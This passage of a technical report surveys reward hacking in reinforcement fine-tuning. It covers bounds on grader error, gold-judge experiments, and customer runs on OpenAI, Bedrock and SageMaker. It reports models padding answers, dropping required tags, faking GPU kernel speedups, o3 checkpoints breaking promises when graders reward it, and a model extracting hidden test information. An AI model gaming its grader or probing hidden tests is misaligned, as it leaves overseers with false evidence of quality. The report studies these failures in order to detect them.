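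The protection can also end abruptly, because each time the trick appears, it becomes more likely to appear again. If one answer in a GRPO group of eight uses the trick and scores 1 while the rest score 0, its advantage is +2.65, about twice the largest advantage in the earlier four-answer example.

### How much error a KL limit allows

If KL can't rule out a particular trick, it might at least limit the total damage. Let the grader's error be its score minus the true score. With both scores between 0 and 1, the error is always between −1 and 1, and its mean can change from the base model to the trained model by at most

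√(2 × KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the general inequality behind this bound. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes a short proof of the same form. For any positive t, the change is at most KL/t + t/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 × KL).

The mean error can change by up to 0.2 at 0.02 nats, 0.5 at 0.125 nats, and 1 at 0.5 nats. At 0.5 nats, a grader that was right on average for the base model could therefore be wrong by the full width of the scale. At 2 nats the limit is 2, the largest change possible, so the bound rules nothing out. In the second table, the model had already moved 1 nat by the time careful answers reached 95%.

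A worse weakness is that the bound can never show that a run helped. The same inequality limits the rise in the grader's own mean score to √(KL/2), which is exactly half the error that the bound allows, so subtracting the possible error from the measured gain always leaves a negative number. A KL limit can still cap the damage from a very short run.

Aouad and colleagues prove that, for a reward model trained on M human comparisons, the real gain stops growing once KL passes roughly the logarithm of M. Doubling the useful amount of drift therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Customers who wrote their grader as a prompt can't use this formula because they have no value for M.

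### When errors have no upper limit

The bound holds only if scores have an upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what can happen when they don't. They treat the grader's score as true quality plus an error, and ask how often the base model's answers have very large errors. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error grows.

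When the error in the score is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high mean score with an arbitrarily small KL from the base model, while being no better than the base model. Suppose the chance that the base model gives an answer with an error above t is 1/t³. A tuned model whose error exceeds a million in one of every 100,000 answers raises its mean score by at least 10, yet its KL is only about 0.0003 nats, which is too small for any practical KL penalty to prevent this.

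If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the result reverses, and true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues looked at two open reward models and found that their scores were consistent with light tails.

With a grader that scores from 0 to 1, a model can't earn high reward at almost no KL, because raising the mean score by 0.5 takes at least 0.5 nats. A grader that adds a point for every policy clause cited, with no maximum, lacks this protection. Capping the score is usually sensible, unless very large values are real, as with a trading system's profits.

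The cap still leaves the ordinary problem in the tables above, where a trick needs only a few nats of drift and earns enough reward to offset them. The reassuring half of the theory mostly no longer applies, because it requires quality to have no ceiling. It also requires the error to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality but is noisy only for mediocre answers, so selecting hard for high scores finds mediocre answers whose errors happened to raise their scores.

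A ceiling does make training less likely to favor tricks if the grader lets honest answers reach full marks. Under the optimal formula, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model, as *GARDO* (2025) shows for image generators. If careful answers in the second example could also score 1, they would outnumber trick answers by 300 to 1 at every β.

### A penalty that is harder on rare answers

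Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace KL with a different measure of drift, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

P is the trained model and Q is the base model. Because χ² divides by Q, it becomes very large when the trained model favors answers that the base model rarely gives. If the trained model always uses a trick that the base model uses once in 1,000 answers, √χ² is about 32 and KL is 6.9. If the base model uses the trick once in a million answers, √χ² rises to about 1,000, while KL only doubles to 13.8.

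They start from the correlation r between grader score and true quality among the base model's answers. As long as r is positive, they prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ grader gain / σ_grader − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Each σ is the standard deviation of that score among the base model's answers. If the bracket is positive, the model has really improved, which the KL bound cannot show. The formula also suggests a penalty of σ_grader × √(1 − r²) on √χ², so a better-correlated grader needs a smaller penalty.

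It works very well on the second invented example, where r is 0.996. At β = 0.05, it guarantees a quality of at least 84.0%, and the actual quality is 84.6%. At β = 0.03, it no longer guarantees any improvement, and quality has fallen below the base model's 30%. The example also shows that a high correlation proves little, since the same grader leads to a model that uses the trick 98.7% of the time at β = 0.02.

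In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the choice between KL and χ² penalties made little difference for language models. They used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the grader. The base model scored 16.37 on the true reward, and training without a penalty reduced that to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a smaller difference than the variation between KL runs. They also chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a customer usually can't do. In the glucose-monitoring and pandemic simulations, the usual penalty on drift in the choice of action at each moment did not clearly beat the base policy. Penalising drift in the situations the system ends up in worked better, which may be relevant to agents that act over many turns.

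Bakshi and Bose derive a related stopping rule from the spread of the grader's errors, and prove that no smaller safety margin is enough if only that spread is known. They estimated the spread from 100 ranked pairs of plans. In two simulated robot tasks, their method was the safest they tried, but the robot still achieved only 86–94% of what it did without any search against the learned reward, so when the grader is poor enough, it is best not to optimise against it at all.

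### What a customer cannot check

The correlation r looks like the easiest quantity in these theorems to measure, but a small sample is likely to miss the answers that determine how much restraint is needed. If a customer in the second example had experts score 100 of the base model's answers to compare with the grader's scores, there would be a 90% chance that the sample contained no trick answers. The experts and the grader would then agree perfectly, giving an estimated r of 1 and a recommended penalty of zero.

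Drift is also hard to measure without the models' answer probabilities. Even with them, χ² is harder to estimate than KL, because a few very unusual answers can make up most of the total.

Dandapanthula and colleagues assume instead that the true reward is close to the judge's score, and concede that this typically can't be verified. In the trivia task, when they corrected the judge using 256 labelled answers from the base model, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%. It fell to 2.1% when they sampled the 256 answers from a reweighted version of the model optimised against the judge. So a customer with a limited budget for expert review will probably learn more about the grader if the experts review answers from a late checkpoint rather than from the base model.

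## Experiments that compare the grader's score with a better measure of quality

To find out when a rising grader score stops reflecting better quality, researchers score a series of checkpoints with both the training grader and a more accurate measure.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI ran an early version of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how human approval changes while a model trains against an imperfect imitation of it, but collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's preferences on 90,000 of the pairs, and kept the other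 10,000 for testing. Then they used PPO to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to score well on one of these smaller models, and tracked the gold model's score during training.

The imitation's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and this curve fitted it well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score since the start of training, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the logarithm is natural. α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Larger imitations had a smaller β and almost the same α, so quality peaked later and higher.

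The peak comes where the slope of the curve is zero. The slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at that point is β × d. It falls back to zero at exp(α/β), which is 2.72 times as far from the starting model. The same formula gives the cost of missing the peak:

| Distance d, as a multiple of the best distance | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
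| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 0% |
| 3 | −30% |

In runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps, and the left-hand column can also be read as steps. Stopping at half the best step loses 15% of the gain, while running to twice the best step loses 39%. If a customer's run follows a similar curve, stopping somewhat too early loses less than running somewhat too long.

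A customer can't calculate the peak in advance, because α and β come from gold scores collected during training. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for one reward model from others of different sizes, because all of them learned from the same gold model. A customer whose grader is a prompt or a program has no similar set of models to predict from.

Estimating the peak from early checkpoints requires more precise measurements than most customers can make. If α is 1, the peak comes at 20 nats when β is 0.4 and at 7.4 nats when β is 0.5. But at 4 nats the two curves differ by only 0.14 standard deviations of the gold score, about the standard error of a test on 50 prompts. The customer would also need KL readings, which the hosted services don't report.

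The formula is also only one of several that fit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the truer score. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d. Two curves that are similar over the existing data can have quite different peaks beyond it.

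The amount of training data for the grader also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the imitations were barely better than guessing. More data improved the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues later tried to derive one from theory.

A KL penalty acted much like early stopping in these experiments. At any given KL from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, but runs with the penalty settled at a smaller KL. The penalty also raised the imitation's score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings. If it holds more widely, customers who can't set a KL penalty lose little, as long as the service keeps early checkpoints.

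The set-up is quite different from a hosted job. The graders were learned models with no maximum score. The gold model was also a learned model of this kind, so the experiment doesn't capture any difference between its scores and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues also expected their curves to stop fitting once models could deliberately manipulate the grader.

### Cheap judges and expensive ones

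A customer with an open-ended task is more likely to use a rubric with a language model as judge, and most of the recent experiments do the same. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows the 2022 design most closely. It uses the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trains smaller judges to imitate it.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and act as the final judge. The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics during training. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 health prompts and, separately, on 1,147 finance prompts. When GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics from the prompts alone, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model peaked early and then fell rapidly. Its scores on professional benchmarks in health and finance also fell.

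The rubrics were much worse at comparing good answers than at comparing ordinary ones. The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which answer was better 66% of the time when both came from the base model, but only 40% of the time when both came from a stronger model, counting ties as errors. A customer who checks a grader on the base model's answers will therefore see accuracy like the 66%, but the grader's accuracy later in the run will be closer to the 40%.

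Zhang and colleagues then showed GPT-4.1 pairs of excellent answers and had it add criteria that distinguished them. After four rounds with answers from a varied set of models, accuracy on the good answers rose to 48%, and quality didn't start to decline until late in training. For the long runs, they plotted the win rate and the benchmarks but not the rubric score, so we can't tell from the plots whether the rubric score on held-out prompts would have revealed the decline.

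The medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, where the stronger judge's score peaked near step 240, does settle it, because the training judge graded the same held-out answers and its score kept rising. That run was one of six without their proposed fix. They trained models of three sizes on medicine and on science, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 20 times the price, as the stronger one. These are the stronger judge's scores, in percent:

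| Model size | Medicine, peak | Medicine, mean of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, mean of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The losses in science are far too large to be noise. For the largest model, quality peaked near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points by step 600. Every answer late in the run was hitting the length limit, so the damage was easy to see by then. The losses in medicine are less certain. Each peak is the highest of about 30 readings, which overstates it a little, and nearly every setting had only one run. In one case, Yang and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings, and the two late averages differed by 3.1 points, about the size of the medical decline in the top row.

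Six hundred steps took the model through the training prompts about 1.3 times, so quality peaked roughly halfway through the first pass and was falling before the model had seen any prompt twice. Limiting a job to one epoch guards against memorising prompts, but it would not have prevented this decline.

As a fix, Yang and colleagues left out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that the model could not rely on any one criterion. This reduced the decline but hardly changed the peak in the medical runs, where the best checkpoints scored between 30.6% and 31.5% across the versions they tried, against 31.2% without the fix. A customer who could identify the best checkpoint in medicine would have gained almost nothing from changing the training method. In science, the best checkpoint was about two points better with the fix.

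### What a better training judge changes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI varied the quality of the training judge. In both medicine and science, they trained the same seven-billion-parameter model once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel used the same rubrics to score answers to 300 held-out prompts.

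With GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's score on held-out prompts rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and peaked partway through. The panel also checked criteria that the judge had only just started to credit. In medicine, it unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. About a third of the false credits across all the runs went to answers that met only some of a criterion's requirements. With gpt-oss-120b, the rejected share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%, and the judge's score and the panel's rose together.

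In all four runs, the training judge's held-out score was highest at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. Anyone choosing by validation reward would have picked a model from the very end. The cost of doing so with GPT-4o-mini depends on the measure:

- By the panel's rubric score, the cost was small. In medical runs with models of three sizes, choosing by the training judge gave up between 0.45% and 1.81% compared with the best checkpoint.
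- On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the seven-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and slipped to 0.277 by step 450. It lost a quarter of its gain.
- When frontier judges compared the final medical model with the base model without seeing a rubric, they rated the final model 2.26 points lower on a seven-point scale.

The last result is much worse than the other two, probably because judges without a rubric could mark answers down for padding and mistakes that the rubric doesn't mention.

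The better training judge reduced this damage but did not remove it. In medicine, the judges without a rubric still rated the final model 0.95 points below the base model, although its rubric scores were near their highest. No stopping rule based on the rubric scores would have ended the run. Mahmoud and colleagues compared only the base and final models this way, so an intermediate checkpoint could have been better than both.

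They also tested a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the same model was to give those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the checkpoint with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13% below that peak. The signal is promising, but it requires the model's answer probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide. It also measures progress towards the rubric, so it misses whatever the rubric leaves out.

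The panel was an imperfect standard. Its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, while GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper judge, scored 75 to 76. The gap was small on these answers, which came from older GPT-4 models that had not trained against any of these judges. It became serious during training, as the model learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini misjudged.

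### Damage within the first 50 steps

Looking for an earlier checkpoint helps only if quality rises before it falls. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one important measure of quality fell from the start.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 steps. A small judge checked each answer against a rubric and added up the points. Afterwards a stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the model on held-out prompts for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score used detailed criteria like those in the training rubrics. The appropriateness score used criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly tells the patient to seek emergency care when necessary.

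Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In another three runs, used to track the decline, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and reached 23.8 by the end, so more than 60% of the loss came in the first sixth of training. The same strong judge produced both scores. A better judge would therefore not have exposed the problem if it had used criteria like the ones in training.

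The base model was the best checkpoint on appropriateness alone, though its cautious answers missed most of the detailed criteria. But when judges from two model families compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the base model, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

The cause was mostly how the grader added up points. Under a simple sum, an easy criterion can be worth as many points as a hard one, so the model can make up for a missed decision by adding unrequested material. After training, it answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

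The researchers could see this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and grading them again. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A customer can run the same test on a grader for the price of a few hundred gradings.

Within reinforcement learning, only changing how the points added up restored much appropriateness while the model kept learning. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met all of it, raised final appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, which also rewrote the groups and added conditions that void them, reached 36.8. Halving the permitted answer length made little difference, and a KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning much. Supervised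 fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset, with no reinforcement learning, reached 66.3, which was higher than any of these and above the base model, though the model's score on a set of medical exam questions fell.

Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, the two judges also disagreed when they had no rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in about 99% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model in 90%. A customer who used only one of these judges would have seen a clear result, with no sign that the other judge contradicted it.

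### Tasks with known answers

Disagreements like this are a reason to run the experiment on a task with objectively correct answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. During training, a language model judged whether each solution was correct, and the researchers then compared the trained models' answers with the correct ones.

The judge accepted more and more solutions in all 11 settings where the researchers logged its verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems did not clearly improve in any of the 12 settings they ran, and the largest average gain was no more than four percentage points. Unlike the medical models, these did not get much worse. The judge's rising score would have made the training look more successful than it was.

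A control run rewarded models for matching the real answers. One model gained 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason it made no progress when trained with the judge's scores. The other gained only 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero, so it may have had little to learn from the task with any grader. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones tended to be fooled less, but the strength of that relationship is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 settings.

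Some models produced correct solutions more often during training without becoming more accurate in the test. Training samples answers at random, while the test took each model's most likely answer. In the settings the researchers checked, the models had mostly learned to give their usual answer more consistently. A customer should therefore test checkpoints with the sampling settings they plan to deploy, because part of a rise in training reward can disappear when the model no longer samples at random.

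Researchers can also plant a known error in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and gives judges known biases to see when a model exploits them. Planting the biases makes it easier to tell when the exploit starts, but the results are less informative about which biases a customer's own judge has.

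### How far a customer's job would get

The judge experiments used open models with roughly half a billion to 32 billion parameters, and most of them ran for longer than a small hosted job. Step counts are hard to compare because batches differ in size, so it helps to count the prompts a model has worked through, including repeats:

| Run | Prompts per step | Point in the run | Prompts by then |
|---|---|---|---|
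| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | 64 | Appropriateness down 20 points, step 50 | 3,200 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | About 64 | Peak of stronger judge's score, near step 200 | About 13,000 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine with GPT-4o-mini | About 130 | Peak on HealthBench, step 200 | About 26,000 |
| Sahoo and Shenk's legal run | 4 | End of run | About 1,900 |
| Bedrock job with 1,000 prompts, on AWS's advice | 128 | End of job, after 6–12 epochs | 6,000–12,000 |

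By this count, the Bedrock job would end shortly before the peak in Yang and colleagues' science run, but well after the medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had lost most of its appropriateness. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model, whose grader never checked whether the answer was right, collapsed after the fewest prompts. The severity of the grader's flaws seems to matter more than the length of the run.

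The comparison probably makes hosted jobs look safer than they are. The three experiments at the top of the table used learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0000042. AWS suggests 0.0001 for Bedrock. LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, but even after dividing by ten, the Bedrock rate is at least twice the highest of the three, so each step of a Bedrock job may change the model more. A small job also repeats its prompts many times, which adds a risk of overfitting that these experiments mostly avoided.

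A larger model offers little protection within the range researchers have tested. Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in medicine, the share of false new credits grew by about 25 percentage points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

### What later checkpoints of o3 paid attention to

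Two checkpoints can give equally good answers even if one is trying to do what the user wants and the other is trying to do what it expects a grader to reward. Ordinary tests can't tell them apart as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a method that can, and applies it to four checkpoints from a single run that trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for capabilities, without any safety training.

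Researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained both on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish.

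| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

What the model had learned about the grader made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points later. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

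Højmark and colleagues also ran a milder version about coding style at all four checkpoints, for example with a grader that prefers single quotation marks and users who prefer double ones. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, which one the models followed changed much less, so the trend doesn't just reflect later models absorbing the documents better. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

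This is weaker evidence about customer runs than the judge experiments are. It comes from a single run at a leading laboratory, on a far larger scale than any hosted job, and it doesn't measure a loss of quality over time. A few hundred steps on security questionnaires may not produce anything like it. But it suggests that customers could also compare checkpoints on prompts where the answer that gets a high score from the grader differs from the one that serves the user. For the questionnaire model, these could be questions that the policy document doesn't cover, where confidently citing the policy would get a high score from the rating model but mislead the reader.

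Hidden tests, the usual independent score for code, need similar care. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing group, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol slipped code into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. A customer who relies on hidden tests should run them where the model's code can't read them or report their contents.

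## Reports from runs on hosted services

Companies that write about their own runs on hosted services usually give the task, the number of training examples and one result for one trained model. They seldom publish anything as complete as the judge experiments, which scored many checkpoints with a second, better measure.

Most of the authors also sell either the training service or a product built on the trained model, and few companies publish failed runs. Their accounts can show that a problem happens on real services, but not how often. They are least informative about the choice of checkpoint, because OpenAI, AWS and the customers whose runs appear below did not publish any comparison between the checkpoint they used and the ones they rejected.

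### A medical run on OpenAI's service

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a tutorial with code and printed results. OpenAI trained o4-mini to answer questions about short patient descriptions with a single phrase, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. OpenAI used 100 questions for training and held out another 100.

OpenAI tried three graders. The first was a program that compared the wording of each answer with that of a reference answer, and reward stayed flat. The second was GPT-4.1 with a rubric that added up points: 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for something in the same disease family and 0.15 for sharing a term with the reference. The rubric deducted nothing for extra material.

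The model soon started padding its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, and scores sometimes jumped by 20 to 30 points. When the reference answer was "aspirin", the model might give a dose of chewable aspirin and add nitroglycerin. Under the rubric, an answer that lists several treatments can earn up to 0.85 as long as one of them is right.

OpenAI describes the problem based on the model's answers, where it was easy to see because the prompt had asked for exactly one phrase. It probably would not have shown up in validation reward, but a count of words per answer would have revealed it.

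In the third grader, GPT-4.1 placed each answer on one of six levels, from the same concept to unrelated, so an answer could no longer get points under several criteria. The level counted for 90% of the score and spelling similarity for 10%, so extra words slightly lowered the score. OpenAI designed and checked this grader partly on padded answers from the exploited run. OpenAI used o3 instead of doctors for the checking, and told readers to have experts do it for any real product.

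The final run made five passes through the training questions. OpenAI then tested the model from the end of the job, and no earlier checkpoint, on the 100 held-out questions. It repeated the test three times and did the same for two untrained models:

| Model | First test | Second test | Third test | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini before training | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o4-mini after training | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
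| o3, untrained | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 |

Every test after training scored higher than every test before it, so the model probably did improve by this grader's measure on these questions. Training added only 0.053, though, which is less than the 0.064 difference between o3's best and worst results. The scores are also validation rewards from the training grader, on the same questions that OpenAI had used for validation during the run, so they don't show whether the answers became medically better.

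OpenAI also printed a histogram of scores and took it as a sign of stronger medical reasoning, but the scores seem to come from the original wording grader instead of the new one. In one case where the reference was "acute rheumatic fever", the trained model gave that answer and added a cause and a mechanism. Its printed score is exactly 0.85, which is what the wording grader gives an answer that contains the whole reference plus extra words. In the histogram, the untrained model has 46 answers in the top two of ten score bands and the trained model has 39. The wording grader is crude, so this doesn't show that the trained model was worse, but the histogram is the only second measure in the tutorial and it slightly favours the untrained model. The rheumatic fever answer also shows that some padding remained under the new grader, as OpenAI acknowledges.

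Training also made the model more expensive to use. It used an average of 1,820 reasoning tokens per question, up from 424. OpenAI presents the longer reasoning as more careful, and it may be, but a customer would pay for about four times as much reasoning to gain five points on the grader's scale. An earlier checkpoint might have had most of the gain at a lower cost. OpenAI's service kept up to three such checkpoints, but the tutorial includes no tests of them.

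### School mathematics on Bedrock

AWS has published two Bedrock runs on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems used in the judge-hacking experiment. The grader compares the model's final number with the correct one, so its score is close to a direct measure of accuracy.

In the first run, from AWS's April 2026 guide, training reward rose from roughly 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9. Validation reward climbed steeply for about 40 steps and then stayed near 0.88. AWS does not name the model or give the number of problems or total steps.

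Accuracy had reached 0.88, so later steps could have added at most 12 points, and probably far less. The model was probably solving many of the problems on every attempt, and it could no longer learn from those.

Later steps may still have made the model cheaper to run by shortening its answers. The average answer shrank from about 625 tokens to about 400 over the run, but AWS doesn't specify how much of that came after step 40. If accuracy was level and answers were still getting shorter, a later checkpoint would be the better choice for a customer who pays by the token. But more training also gives the model more chances to lose skills that mathematics problems don't test, and AWS published no measure of those skills. Anyone with both checkpoints could choose between them by comparing their accuracy, answer length and results on a few unrelated tasks.

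In the second run, a small one from March 2026, AWS trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 67 steps of four problems each, or one pass through about 268 problems. Training reward rose from about 0.56 to between 0.85 and 0.97 by the middle of the run.

Because there was only one pass, every problem was new to the model when it came up. Training reward was therefore a fair measure of performance on unseen problems, though a noisy one, since a single problem accounts for a quarter of each reading. AWS's request to start the job includes no validation problems, and its sample code lists the saved checkpoints, then goes straight to using the finished model. Testing a checkpoint from the middle of the run on a few hundred fresh problems would have shown whether the second half was worth paying for.

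### An agent on SageMaker

SageMaker can also train agents, which complete a task over several turns by calling tools and reading the results. AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* describes how the company's researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B on SOP-Bench, an Amazon benchmark of business tasks with written procedures. They first trained on all the tasks together, but the tasks competed and reward fluctuated, so they switched to a single task, aircraft inspection. In this task, the agent must look up inspection results and return a short form with fields such as whether the aircraft is ready.

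AWS recommends setting up a separate evaluation and running both the base model and a frontier model through it before writing the reward. For this task, the evaluation gave credit only if every field on the form was right. The reward could give partial credit, such as for five fields out of six, so that the model had something to learn from even when no attempt was perfect.

The researchers describe two cases in which the reward and the evaluation disagreed, possibly in the same run. In one, the benchmark read the form only if the agent put it inside a particular tag, but the reward also accepted a different tag. The model learned to drop the tag that the benchmark needed, and the evaluation score fell while the reward rose.

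In this case the strict evaluation may have overstated the damage. If the form inside the wrong tag was correct, renaming the tag with a line of code would have recovered it, and a late checkpoint that scored badly could have been the best one available. AWS suggests tracking overall success, the accuracy of each field, and the share of attempts that produce a readable form. With those figures, a customer could tell a formatting fault from a wrong answer before rejecting a checkpoint.

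In the other account, training reward stalled at about 3.7 out of a possible 5, validation reward fell, and the trained model did worse than the base model on the separate evaluation. The researchers read the agent's attempts and found that the fault was in the prompt, whose worked example left out a field that the correct answers required and used the wrong tag. A customer who mistook these results for ordinary overfitting would have gone back to an earlier checkpoint, but no checkpoint could have been reliable with that prompt.

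They corrected the example, removed a field the agent could not answer, and trained again. AWS reports that task success rose by 13 percent and field accuracy by about 16 percent. It gives no starting figures, and it isn't clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains. A 13 percent relative gain on a success rate of 30 percent would be about four points. AWS reports final gains for only this task, though the benchmark covers 12 business areas.

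The AWS guide also gives a simpler rule that if training reward climbs while validation reward stays flat, the model is hacking the reward. This rule has the same weakness as Microsoft's advice about diverging rewards, and it would fail to detect a reward function that accepts the wrong tag. AWS warns that SageMaker's evaluation jobs use the customer's reward function, and recommends scoring the same attempts again with a stricter program.

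In AWS's experience, most failures could be identified within about 30 steps. That suggests running the first independent test early, though this covers only the failures AWS noticed.

### Customers' coding agents

AI Engineer's *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) is a write-up of a talk in which two members of OpenAI's fine-tuning team described runs by four customers, all of whom were building coding tools.

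| Customer and task | Training examples | What the grader rewarded | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition: choosing which files to edit | About 100, then 1,000 | Overlap with the files that users really changed | Up 5 points with 100 examples and 10 with 1,000 |
| Qodo: answering questions about large codebases | About 1,000 | Share of the relevant facts retrieved | From 0.68 to 0.74 |
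| Cosine: changing code in large codebases | Not given | Passing tests, then good style | Best results on several unnamed benchmarks |
| Mako: writing fast programs for graphics chips | About 100 | Correct output and speed | Best of three attempts beat the previous best by 72% |

Qodo's result measures the same quantity that its grader rewarded, so it isn't an independent score. A model could raise it by fetching more of everything, because the measure doesn't penalise irrelevant facts. That probably didn't happen, since the trained model took 10–15% fewer steps with its tools. The talk did not make clear what Cognition's points measure.

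Cosine's first grader gave partial credit for attempts, and the model began improving its style and tone instead of reliably writing working code. Cosine then gave no credit to code that failed its tests. Successes became rare, so Cosine used larger batches and more compute to find enough of them to learn from. The stricter grading resembles the grouping of criteria that helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

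Mako read its model's early attempts and found seven kinds of cheating, including handing back the reference code the model was supposed to improve. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that appears to cover the same project, lists six. In one, the model called the standard library to do the work, then passed the result through a custom program that only copied it. In another, it wrote an optimised version behind a condition that was never met. The paper's grader gave zero unless a code check confirmed that the custom program could really run, and GPT-5 then looked for both known and unfamiliar tricks.

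After fine-tuning on 1,000 problems, GPT-5 solved 77.0% of 264 benchmark problems on the first attempt, up from 43.7%. This is stronger evidence than a rubric score, because the test runs each program and compares its output with the right one. But the test uses the same checks for cheating as the reward, so a trick that those checks missed would raise both. Tehrani and colleagues call the 264 problems a validation set in some places and a test set in others, and don't say which checkpoint scored 77.0%. If they chose it by its score on those problems, 77.0% is a little too high, but that could hardly account for a gain of 33 points.

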